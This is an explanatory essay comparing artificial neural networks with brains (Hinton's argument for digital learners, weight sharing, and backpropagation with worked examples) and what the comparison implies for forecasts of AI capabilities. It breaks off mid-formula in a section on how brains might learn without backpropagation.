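# Which advantages of artificial neural networks over brains matter for forecasts of AI capabilities

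## The claim that artificial networks learn better than brains

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins all run on such networks. The idea came from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple logical switches, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that learned by changing the strengths of the connections between its artificial cells. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to make such networks work, assumed for most of his career that the brain was the better learner and that artificial networks would improve as they became more like it. In 2023 he changed his mind and argued that networks on digital computers probably learn better than brains.

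The claim matters for AI forecasts because forecasters often use the human brain, the one familiar example of general intelligence, to guess how large a network or how much computing an equally able machine would need. Those guesses will be too high if machines learn better than brains, and too low if they learn worse.

### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. When it receives enough excitation, it fires, sending a burst of electricity down a long fibre called the axon. This releases chemicals at the far end that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse, and brains learn in large part by strengthening some synapses and weakening others. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections,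 and runs on about 20 watts, roughly twice the power of an LED bulb.

An artificial network is a much simpler version of this. Each unit has a number called its activity. To calculate a unit's activity, the program multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. A weight (or parameter) is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. It corresponds roughly to the strength of a synapse in a brain.

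In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton explained how sums like these can pick out a bird in a photograph. A unit might be connected to a column of three pixels on the left, with weights of +1, and a column of three on the right, with weights of −1. If the two columns are equally bright, their contributions cancel and the unit stays at zero. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.9 and the right ones 0.1, the total is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4, and the unit becomes active. The unit therefore detects an edge that is brighter on the left. A second layer of units can combine edges into a point that might be a beak, or into a rough circle that might be an eye. A third layer responds to an eye and a beak in the right positions for a head, and the final "bird" unit adds up the evidence from heads, feet and wing tips.

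A network that did this well might need a billion weights, too many to set by hand, so training sets them. The weights start at random values. The program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer and expresses the mismatch as one number, the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. The program then computes the gradient, a list with one number for each weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next example.

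A network with a single weight can show the arithmetic of training. Suppose the weight w is 0.5, the input x is 2, and the right answer is 3. The output wx is 1, and the error, measured as the squared difference, is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2x(wx − 3) = −8, which is negative, so raising w will reduce the error. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. With a multiplier of 0.05, w rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error falls to 1.44.

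When a network has billions of weights in many layers, it is hard to compute the gradient at all, because a weight near the input affects the output only through the layers after it. The backpropagation algorithm computes the exact gradient for all the weights in one backward pass, from the output to the input. In an influential 1986 paper, Hinton and colleagues showed how to train networks with it.

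Brains also have to work out which connections were responsible for an error and how each should change, a problem researchers call credit assignment. The Indian Panorama's *AI scientists are producing new theories of how the brain learns* notes that a single task may involve millions of neurons, and that scientists have long puzzled over how the brain finds the synapses to alter. Hinton said on the podcast that nobody knows how a brain gets the information it needs to decide whether to strengthen or weaken a connection.

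After training, developers normally freeze a model's weights and deploy it, which means running copies of it for users. A brain has no such separation between learning and use. A deployed model can still pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message (few-shot learning), but this doesn't change its weights.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he also left partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Hinton's lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* is the most compact statement of his reasoning. He had made nearly the same case in a talk in Cambridge in May 2023, summarised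 in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

The argument begins with the design of digital computers. Engineers designed them so that a person could tell them exactly what to do, so every machine has to carry out the same instructions in exactly the same way. This requires precise manufacturing and a great deal of energy, but it makes software separable from hardware. Everything a trained network has learned is stored in its weights, which can be saved as a file. If the machine breaks, another machine can load the file and run the same model, which is why Hinton calls digital models immortal.

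A computer that learns what to do has less need of exact instructions, so engineers could give up the separation of software from hardware. Analogue hardware would store each weight as a physical property of the device, such as a component's conductance (how easily it conducts electricity). The current through the component equals the applied voltage multiplied by the conductance, so the component itself performs the multiplication, using very little energy. No two such devices would be quite alike, and a good learning procedure would exploit the quirks of the device it ran on. The learned settings would therefore be useless in any other device, and the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and the brain is his model for it.

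Mortal learners can still teach one another. A younger device can watch what an older one produces and learn to imitate it, much as a student does with a teacher, though Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Digital copies have a faster way. Because they start out identical, any given weight plays the same role in every copy, whereas no synapse in one person's head has an exact partner in someone else's. So a thousand copies can study a thousand different sets of data. Each works out how it would change its own weights, and then every copy applies the average of all the changes:

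new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change₁₀₀₀) / 1000

Every copy now benefits from data it never processed. Hinton told the BBC that it was "as if you had 10,000 people" and whatever one of them learned, all of them knew (Fortune, 2023). The copies also exchange far more information than people do through speech. Hinton estimates that the exchange is something like a trillion bits for a model with a trillion weights (quoted in CEOInterviews).

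Digital hardware also suits backpropagation, which traces the steps of a computation in reverse and so needs an exact description of them. A quirky analogue device does not provide one. According to Hinton, backpropagation also scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware. He concludes that big digital systems are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

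At a panel in October 2023, Hinton said he had believed for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but that he no longer believed this, according to the transcript from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM 2023). He had changed his mind that spring while thinking about analogue computation as a way to save energy; a profile in TIME dates the "slow eureka moment" to February. He said digital intelligence uses too much energy to have evolved, so "It needed us to create it." He still held his new view in a June 2026 interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, where he again described the averaging of weights as something "much better than our brains".

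### How much the argument establishes

The part about copying is an engineering fact, and people who disagree with Hinton on other matters accept it. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher on the same panel, thinks that some kinds of knowledge require a body, but he listed copying among the "unfair advantages" of machines because they can pass on what they have learned as a batch of parameters, which people cannot do.

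The claim that artificial networks have a better learning algorithm has weaker support. Hinton bases it on a comparison of how many connections networks and brains have and how much they know. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his figures of between 500 billion and a trillion connections in the technology behind ChatGPT and 100 trillion in a brain. Yet Hinton said that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and suggested that perhaps it had a "much better learning algorithm". In a television interview that Digital Scholarship excerpts, he also inferred that a chatbot has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

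Those numbers have other possible explanations. A chatbot trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a mediocre learner with that much data may end up knowing more facts than an excellent learner with less. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet on that panel to the coal and oil that happened to be in the ground when the Industrial Revolution needed them. If that comparison is right, much of the credit belongs to the data. A brain also uses its connections for balance, sight, appetite and many other things that a general knowledge quiz doesn't test. Nor is a synapse equivalent to a weight. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. The comparison does show that a trillion weights can store a huge amount of factual knowledge, but it gives little indication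 of how much the algorithm learns from each example.

The opposing view starts from that last quantity, because brains learn from far less data than artificial networks do. If a learning algorithm is judged by how much it learns from limited experience, the brain may well have the better one. Hamilton describes this as the long-standing view among researchers. Hinton replied at the MIT panel that people had been making an unfair comparison, between an MIT undergraduate and a network that starts from nothing. When the undergraduate and an already trained large language model are given a new task, the difference in how many examples they need becomes much smaller, because both bring rich prior knowledge to it. This is a good reply about new tasks, but it leaves open how each of them acquired that knowledge. The model got it from an immense quantity of text, while the undergraduate got it from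 some twenty years of life and from whatever evolution built into the brain. Researchers do not agree on whether to count evolution as part of the training.

### What an advantage can save

One problem with the claim is that "better at learning" can mean reaching the same ability with fewer parameters, fewer examples, less computation, or less calendar time. Researchers count computation in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations of a training run. The brain is far more energy-efficient, but energy matters here mostly because it affects the price of computation.

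An advantage in one of these quantities need not be an advantage in the others. Suppose that training a model on one machine would take 1,000 days. If the data is split among 1,000 identical copies that pool their weight changes, and the pooling takes no time, training takes one day. The amounts of data and arithmetic stay the same, but the memory required rises a thousandfold because every copy stores all the weights. Hinton's example of 10,000 people who share everything they learn also describes an advantage in calendar time, while his comparison of a trillion connections with 100 trillion concerns parameters. Neither would settle an argument about data, which is the quantity that defenders of the brain have in mind, so both sides can be right.

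In machine learning, "architecture" usually refers to a network's wiring, meaning how many layers it has and which units connect to which. In the sense that matters for forecasting, an architectural advantage can lie in the wiring, the learning algorithm or the type of hardware. Hinton's argument rests on the last two and hardly involves wiring.

### Forecasts of dates and forecasts of speed

Forecasters ask when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing the work of a professional researcher, and how fast its abilities will improve, especially once AI systems are doing much of the research on AI. Forecasts of the first kind are called timelines. An advantage over brains may affect the answer to one of these questions but not the other.

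The comparison between the sizes of artificial networks and brains affects forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability. According to a calculation in TIME's profile, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years at the rate models were then growing. Forecasters who think a machine needs as many connections as a brain would wait for that point, but they would have no reason to if they accepted Hinton's inference that a trillion digital connections already do more than 100 trillion biological ones. A participant in the online discussion *how do short-timeliners reason about the differences between brain and AI?* similarly argued that GPT-4 far exceeded any individual's factual knowledge with perhaps a hundredth of the parameters, which would have seemed very unlikely in a forecast based on the brain. The participant was less sure where the advantage came from,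 and suggested the data, the architecture and the hardware as possible sources.

Being able to run thousands of copies of an AI researcher doesn't make the first one arrive sooner, because there is nothing to copy until it exists. Once it does, its developers can run as many copies as their computers can hold, without the decades it takes to raise and educate a person. This could greatly change the speed of later progress. Pooling weight changes during training shortens the training run, so it can affect both that speed and when the first AI researcher arrives.

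## Weight sharing, or using the same parameters in many places

An artificial neural network can use the same weight in many places, which researchers call weight sharing. For example, a network that detects edges in a photograph applies the same few weights at every position, whereas a brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. One weight can therefore do the job of thousands of synapses, although Hinton's comparison of a trillion weights with 100 trillion synapses treats the two as rough equivalents.

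Weight sharing makes artificial networks smaller and lets them learn some things from fewer examples. It may also explain why image models with about a billion parameters perform so well compared with the visual cortex, which could have a hundred times as many.

### Sharing across an image

The edge detector in the bird example responded to one spot in the photograph. Birds can appear anywhere, so the network needs the same detector everywhere. For a single row of pixels, a detector might have two weights, +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right one. If the brightnesses are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, sliding the detector along the row gives 0, 0.8, 0 and 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the same weights give 0, 0, 0.8 and 0, so the network can detect the edge in its new position without learning anything new.

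Sliding a small set of weights over an input like this is called convolution, and a network that relies on it is a convolutional network. The idea goes back to the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima described in 1980, after neurophysiologists had found edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex of cats. According to xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, a neuroscience blog post, Fukushima wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses organise themselves into identical sets, or by what mechanism they could.

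A layer of ordinary size illustrates how much sharing reduces the number of weights. Suppose the input is a grid of 56 × 56 positions with 64 numbers at each position, one for each channel (detector) in the previous layer. The output has the same shape. Each output number depends on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the input across all 64 channels, so it needs 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and the 64 output channels together need 576 × 64 = 36,864. A convolutional layer uses the same 36,864 weights at all 3,136 positions. A locally connected layer has the same connections but separate weights at each position, so it needs 36,864 × 3,136, or about 116 million. A fully connected layer needs even more, because every output depends on every input.

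| Layer | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Locally connected (unshared) | 116 million | 116 million |
| Convolutional (shared) | 36,864 | 116 million |

Local wiring reduces both the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic, and brains have local wiring too. Sharing reduces only the number of weights. The convolutional layer still multiplies 576 inputs by 576 weights for each output number, so it does exactly as much arithmetic per image as the unshared layer. It runs faster on real hardware because a chip also spends time fetching numbers from memory, and at four bytes per weight, the shared weights take up 147 kilobytes and the unshared ones 462 megabytes. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2021) gives the savings in memory and running time as a reason to keep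 using convolutional networks as models of the brain, even though real neurons cannot share weights.

Sharing can also save data, because each shared weight learns from every position. If E is the error and w₁, w₂ and so on stand for the uses of one weight w at different positions, then

gradient for w = ∂E/∂w₁ + ∂E/∂w₂ + … + ∂E/∂w₃₁₃₆

One image therefore provides 3,136 contributions to the gradient for each shared weight, compared with one for an unshared weight. These contributions are worth far less than 3,136 independent examples because neighbouring parts of a photograph look alike. If weight sharing reduces the number of images the network needs, training takes less computation in total, although the computation per image stays the same.

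### Sharing across time and text

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running state, a list of numbers that summarises what has come so far. At each step it computes

new state = f(W × old state + U × new input)

where W and U are tables of weights and f is a simple rule like the one that replaces negative totals with zero. The same W and U serve for the tenth word and the thousandth. A brain can do this as well, since a synapse that was there a moment ago is still there now. Working out how the weights should change after a long sequence is another matter, but in the number of parameters a brain loses nothing to a recurrent network.

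Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, share weights across positions in a text. The program splits the text into words or fragments of words and represents each by a list of numbers. Within each layer, it multiplies the list at every position by the same tables of weights, and a step called attention then combines information from different positions. If each list has 4,096 numbers, one such table has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 17 million. Separate tables for 8,000 positions would need 134 billion. Pogodin and colleagues point out that transformers that process images similarly cut the picture into patches and apply the same weights to each patch.

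A person reads one word after another, so the same synapses can process all of them. A transformer in training applies the same parameters to every word of a passage at once. Compared with a human reader, weight sharing therefore saves it time but hardly any parameters. Vision is different because a scene reaches the whole retina at once, so the same synapses can't process all of it.

### Why a synapse cannot be in two places

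A computer stores a weight as a number in memory, so the processor can use the same weight for the top left corner of an image and again for the bottom right. A synapse stores its strength in the same junction that passes on the signal, so a detector for another part of the visual field needs its own synapses. To keep the detectors identical while the animal learns, the brain would have to copy every change in a synapse to all its counterparts, and nobody has found a mechanism that does this.

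Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, add that the problem affects any physical network, including one made of silicon. It is hard to make thousands of connections equal and to keep them equal despite microscopic disturbances. Neurons also branch in complicated ways, so two neighbouring neurons are unlikely even to have the same pattern of connections.

### How many examples sharing saves

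It is surprisingly hard to prove that weight sharing reduces the amount of training data a network needs. A fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one if training sets most of its weights to zero and repeats the same remaining weights at every position, so a proof has to account for the training method as well as the architecture.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, got around this with a symmetry argument. An image with d pixels can be treated as a point in a space with d axes. A fully connected network that starts from random weights (drawn from a bell curve) and trains by ordinary gradient descent has no preferred directions in this space, so it does equally well on average if all the training and test images are rotated there in the same way. A network that can learn one task must therefore be able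 to learn every rotated version of it. Specifying a rotation takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, and a yes-or-no label provides very little information, so the number of examples has to grow roughly as d².

The task was to say whether the squares of the first half of a list of random numbers add up to more than the squares of the second half. A small convolutional network learns this to a given accuracy from a fixed number of examples, however long the list. Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, lacks the rotational symmetry, and for methods like it the paper proves a smaller gap. To tell two adjacent white pixels from two separated ones in an image of d pixels, a fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples, while a convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on d.

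These results compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones, so they combine the benefits of weight sharing and local wiring. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, separated the two by adding a locally connected network without weight sharing. On an artificial task where each input has 4d values, the fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples, the local network d, and the convolutional network log² d. When d is around 1,000, doubling it doubles the number of examples the local network needs but adds only about a fifth to the number the convolutional network needs.

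The result that bears most directly on vision comes from Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. Their artificial image consists of k patches with d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, with noise added. The others contain only noise. The network has to tell the pattern from its negative, wherever it is. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with σ² as the strength of the noise, they proved that

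- a fully connected network needs at least σ²k²d examples
- an unshared local network needs at least σ²kd
- a convolutional network needs at most σ²(k + d)

With 100 patches of 100 numbers each, kd is 10,000 and k + d is 200, a ratio of 50. The gap arises because the unshared network has a separate detector for each patch, and the pattern appears in each detector's patch in only one example out of k, so the network has to learn the same thing k times. The shared detector learns from every example. Lahoti and colleagues also showed that a form of gradient descent achieves the figure for the convolutional network. Wang and Wu's result is about the best-fitting network and doesn't show whether training would find it.

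The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer, patches that don't overlap, a single pattern that is equally likely to be anywhere, and bell-curve noise. The most important assumption for a comparison with brains is that training has no built-in preference for any pattern and passes nothing between patches. Animals violate this if they are born with useful detectors or if their visual areas learn from each other. The theorem therefore shows the disadvantage of having neither weight sharing nor a substitute for it, and brains may well have some substitute.

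The saving also depends on the same pattern appearing in different places. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) studies a task in which the answer depends on a few neighbouring inputs whose position never changes. Sharing gives no benefit there, and the paper proves much the same positive result for local networks without weight sharing as for convolutional ones.

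### What happens when networks stop sharing

Ott and colleagues tried this on two small image datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They built convolutional networks with three layers of filters, and versions with separate weights at every position. They trained both kinds on randomly shifted images, because an animal in a moving world sees the same object in many positions.

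Weight sharing made little difference on digits, where the best accuracies were 99.3% with it and 99.2% without. On CIFAR-10 they were 77.4% and 73.2%. Ott and colleagues describe the unshared networks as matching the standard ones, which overstates the result, given the four-point gap on an easy benchmark. Their more interesting finding is that training on shifted images made the separate filters more alike, although nothing required them to match. Nearby filters resembled each other more than distant ones. Training on rotated images did not have this effect. So networks can learn an approximate form of sharing from experience alone, if the experience is varied in the right way.

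Convolution also did not guarantee that a network would recognise an object wherever it appeared in an image. After training on unshifted digits, both kinds of network classified only about 37% of shifted digits correctly, because the layers after the convolutions still depended on position.

Pogodin and colleagues went on to a much harder test, ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs. They also proposed a mechanism by which a brain might keep separate weights similar. It alternates ordinary training, during which the weights at different positions drift apart, with a phase that resembles sleep. In the sleep phase, sideways connections within a layer produce repeating patterns of activity, so that all the neurons in a group receive the same input x. The weights wᵢ of neuron i then change in proportion to

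−(zᵢ − z̄) x − γ(wᵢ − wᵢ,start)

where zᵢ is the neuron's response, z̄ is the average response of the group, and wᵢ,start is the neuron's weights when the phase began. Suppose two neurons have weights of 0.4 and 0.8 on an input of 1. The average response is 0.6, so the lower weight rises and the higher one falls until both are close to 0.6. The small term with γ holds the weights near what they had learned while awake, so that noise doesn't carry them off. This is a local learning rule, one that uses only signals physically available at the connection, because an inhibitory neuron linked to the whole group could supply the average.

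| Network (% of test images correct) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.3 | 59.2 | 38.6 | 63.5 |
| Unshared | 80.9 | 49.8 | 29.6 | 46.7 |
| Unshared, 16 shifted copies of each image | 85.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | not tested |
| Unshared, sleep every 100 batches | 82.0 | 52.8 | 37.1 | 54.5 |
| Unshared, sleep every 10 batches | 85.1 | 55.7 | 37.4 | 59.3 |
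| Unshared, sleep after every batch | 87.4 | 58.7 | 41.6 | 61.7 |

Giving up weight sharing lowers accuracy on ImageNet by almost 17 points, and the most frequent sleep schedule recovers all but two of them. Pogodin and colleagues regard that schedule, with a sleep phase after every 256 images, as too frequent to be realistic. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), Hinton estimated that people make about a billion fixations (the moments when the eyes rest on something) in their first ten years, or roughly 270,000 a day. The least frequent schedule in the ImageNet test allowed about a tenth as many images between sleeps, 25,600, and it already lost nine points. A slower learning rate might make up for this, because the weights would drift less between sleeps, but training would take longer.

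The experiment was also less biological than the proposal. To save time, Pogodin and colleagues set the weights in each group directly to their average instead of simulating the sleep phase. They trained the networks by backpropagation and reported a single ImageNet run for each setting. The results are good evidence that approximate sharing is enough for high accuracy, but whether a brain achieves it this way is still a guess. The sleeping network also has to store all its weights separately, so sharing reduces the data it needs but not the memory.

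Making neighbouring units similar is not enough to match the accuracy of weight sharing. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained networks without weight sharing on photographs of 565 kinds of object, with a penalty for differences between the weights of adjacent units. These networks got between 34.5% and 36.0% right, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 36.9% for the same kind of network without the penalty and 43.2% for a convolutional network, which shares weights. The penalty did produce smooth maps of preferred edge directions like those in the visual cortex of primates.

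### The brain's other substitutes

Some detectors are inborn, and mice develop many of the simple ones, for edges and motion, before their eyes open. Every cell carries the same genome, so one set of developmental instructions can build similar circuits all over the visual cortex. This is a kind of sharing, but the instructions can't be updated within a lifetime, and evolution hasn't had time to produce detectors for recent things such as written letters.

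Eye movements may help with those. Vision is far sharper at the centre of gaze than at the edges, and people turn their eyes towards whatever they want to examine. The same synapses can then process one object after another, as they process one word after another in reading, and a detailed detector for faces or letters is needed mainly at the centre. This can't be the whole explanation, because people can also read letters some distance from where they are looking. Perhaps they learn to do so separately for different parts of the visual field. Eye movements also provide shifted views of the same thing, but in the experiments of Pogodin and colleagues, even 16 shifted copies of each image closed only about half of the gap.

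Hinton's 2021 paper offers a more ambitious answer to biologists who object to weight sharing because they see no way to copy the weights. He argued that the weights need not be equal as long as the circuits compute the same function. In his scheme, the cortex has many columns, each receiving input from a different location. Each column predicts what is at its location and learns to move its prediction towards a consensus that includes the predictions of other columns whose locations fall on the same object. Knowledge thus passes between columns through their outputs, as it does from a teacher to a student.

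Hinton used this to address a statistical puzzle. He estimated that the visual system has about 10¹³ synapses, yet a child has only about 10⁹ fixations from which to set them. If, say, 10⁴ columns all learn roughly the same function, each has about 10⁹ synapses, and together they receive about 10¹³ training examples. That makes the problem look much more manageable, though many of the examples are nearly the same. Hinton conceded that this kind of teaching is less effective than real weight sharing, and he had no working implementation of the full design.

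A brain may be better off without exact sharing in some respects. Hinton noted that his columns could cope with a retina whose resolution falls off towards the edge, which is awkward for a convolutional network. xcorr adds more broadly that the world does not look the same in every direction. The ground is usually below the sky, people mostly see hands low in their field of view, and they tend to look at faces, so it can help to have different detectors for different parts of the visual field. Human vision does seem to have such biases. Lu and colleagues measured how well people recognise objects in different positions, and their unshared networks with smooth maps matched the pattern better than convolutional networks did, though they were seven or eight points less accurate.

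### Image models and the visual cortex

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge raised the puzzle of why image and speech models seemed to need far fewer parameters than the corresponding brain areas, while language models did not. The original Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, had 890 million parameters, and Whisper, which transcribes speech in many languages, had 1.6 billion. Millidge had estimated the visual cortex at around 100 billion parameters, if not more, and the auditory cortex at slightly less. He thought language models had reached human levels of factual knowledge somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were in the same range as his estimate for the brain's language areas.

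The amount of training data did not obviously explain the difference. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 2 billion images. A person who takes in ten images a second for 18 hours a day sees about 230 million a year, so a child would reach 2 billion in about nine years. Millidge called these assumptions aggressive, and successive views of the same room are far more repetitive than pictures from the internet. Language models, by contrast, are trained on far more text than any person could read.

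The savings from weight sharing are certainly large enough to close a hundredfold gap. In the 56 × 56 layer, the unshared version had 3,136 times as many weights. In Hinton's illustration, dividing 10¹³ synapses among 10⁴ similar columns leaves 10⁹ each, which is about the number of parameters in Stable Diffusion. That agreement is weak evidence, because Hinton picked the number of columns for convenience and his synapse count is a hundred times Millidge's estimate of parameters.

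Millidge listed the duplication of simple filters among the possible explanations, but he doubted that it was enough, because newer image models were replacing convolutions with transformers. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, replied that image transformers also share weights, in a different way. A graphics chip can run one small network over a stream of image patches. A brain works at roughly 100 steps a second and has to react quickly, so it needs a circuit wide enough to take in the whole scene at once. Cannell is right that image transformers share weights, and this removes Millidge's main objection.

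Cannell also had an explanation for why weight sharing saves less in language than in vision. At the finest scale, the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a small amount of code can describe what happens at any place and time. For example, an edge looks the same anywhere in an image. Larger and more abstract things follow more varied and specific rules, so each rule applies in fewer places. Sharing should therefore save a great deal in the early stages of vision and progressively less as processing becomes more abstract, with language among the most abstract cases. Another participant objected that the visual cortex receives input from the same uniform world and should benefit too. Cannell agreed about the input, but answered that the visual cortex has no practical way to exploit the uniformity by sharing weights.

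This fits the theorems, in which the saving grows with the number of places where the same pattern can appear. Cannell made the stronger claim that the benefit falls off exponentially with abstraction, but he gave no measurements. Another, simpler reason to expect little advantage in language is that people take in words one at a time. A brain therefore doesn't need a separate copy of its language circuits for each position in a sentence, so a machine has much less duplication to avoid.

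Other explanations may account for part of the gap. Image generators don't have to cope with moving scenes, two eyes or constant eye movements, and Millidge thought that handling video properly might take ten or a hundred times as many parameters. Stable Diffusion also saves parameters by using the same weights at each of many steps as it gradually turns noise into a picture. Brains can reuse parameters over time too, but they have very little time to do so in tasks such as spotting a predator.

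Millidge returned to the question in 2024 and concluded that much of the puzzle had gone away. Language models with 7 billion parameters or fewer were by then outperforming GPT-3. Developers had trained the earlier, larger models on too little text for their size, and had since learned to train small models on much more text, which was probably better chosen too. He now estimated that human-level vision and hearing need between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and thought that the best language models with 70 billion covered most of the human range, so language needed perhaps ten times as many parameters as the senses. He now suspected that brains use their parameters inefficiently in general, because of poorer data, biological limits on their wiring or a worse learning algorithm.

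The revision weakens the case for sharing as the main explanation. Most of the contrast between vision and language that Cannell set out to explain came from how people had trained language models. If a 7-billion-parameter model can do what once took 175 billion, the number of parameters needed also depends heavily on the amount of training data, and a child who hears a tiny fraction of that text may need a different balance of parameters and data. Sharing remains a good explanation for some of the surplus in the early visual areas, where the duplication is obvious. It explains much less about reasoning and planning, which Millidge still considered human strengths in 2024.

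A forecast that counts the synapses of the visual cortex will overstate the number of weights a machine needs to see, possibly by a factor of a hundred or more. It won't overstate the arithmetic in the same way, because a convolutional network has to carry out the multiplications at every position, just as the duplicated synapses do. Weight sharing therefore shouldn't change a forecast based on the brain's operations per second, unless the forecast also uses the number of parameters to estimate how much training data the machine will need. Counting 116 million weights where 36,864 would be enough then greatly overstates the training required. Weight sharing also isn't a reason to expect AI to progress faster than it has so far, because networks have used it since the neocognitron and past trends already include its benefits.

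## Backpropagation and why a brain cannot run it as computers do

Weight sharing reduces the number of weights a network has to learn, but training still has to adjust each of them. Backpropagation calculates exactly how every weight should change, all at once, using about as much computation as running the network two more times. Nobody has found a mechanism that would let a brain do the same. How much of a disadvantage this is for the brain depends on how well the alternatives work. Even the crudest alternative, random trial and error, works far better in large language models than a simple calculation suggests.

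### Deriving the gradient

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. Let uⱼᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from hidden unit j to the output. The forward pass, which runs the network from input to output, computes

aⱼ = uⱼ₁x₁ + uⱼ₂x₂

hⱼ = f(aⱼ)

y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

E = (y − t)²

where f replaces negative totals with zero, t is the right answer and E is the error.

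Backpropagation starts at the end and works out how E responds to each quantity in turn. If y rises slightly, E changes at the rate δ = 2(y − t). Raising v₁ raises y by h₁ times as much, so the gradient for v₁ is δh₁. Raising h₁ raises y by v₁ times as much, which shows how E responds to the hidden unit, and from there the same reasoning leads back to the weights that feed it. The results are

gradient for vⱼ = δ × hⱼ

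δⱼ = δ × vⱼ × f′(aⱼ)

gradient for uⱼᵢ = δⱼ × xᵢ

where f′ is the slope of f, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The number δⱼ is the unit's error signal. The gradient for any weight is the activity of the unit it comes from multiplied by the error signal of the unit it leads to. In a deeper network, the middle step repeats layer by layer, and a unit that feeds several others adds up the error signals that come back from them.

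Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the right answer is 1, and the weights are those in the table. The hidden totals are 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 and 1 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The output is 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the error is 1 and δ is −2. The hidden error signals are −2 × 1 = −2 and −2 × −2 = 4.

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After one step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −2 | 1.02 |
| v₂ | −2 | −1 | −1.99 |
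| u₁₁ | 0.5 | −2 | 0.52 |
| u₁₂ | 0.25 | −4 | 0.29 |
| u₂₁ | 1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| u₂₂ | −0.25 | 8 | −0.33 |

With the new weights, the output is 0.525 and the error falls from 1 to 0.23. The second hidden unit has a positive error signal even though the output was too low, because its outgoing weight is negative. Making the unit less active raises the output, which reduces the error.

The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication. The backward pass needs one multiplication to get the weight's gradient and another to send an error signal back through the weight, so it costs about twice as much. (The first layer skips the second of these, because nothing lies before it. The example takes six multiplications forward and eight backward, and the ratio approaches two as layers are added.)

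The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to change one weight at a time and rerun the network. Raising u₂₂ by 0.01 raises the error from 1 to 1.0816, a rate of about 8.2, close to the exact value of 8. For a network with a billion weights, this method would take a billion forward passes per update, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of two.

Backpropagation needs extra memory because the program has to keep every activity until the backward pass reaches it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that training with backpropagation and the Adam method took up to 12 times as much memory as running the same model. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could run a model with 30 billion weights but train one with only 2.7 billion.

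### Obstacles in a brain

A brain need not calculate a gradient to learn, but it can't ignore it either. As Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, explain, a set of small changes reduces the error only if

gradient₁ × change₁ + gradient₂ × change₂ + … < 0

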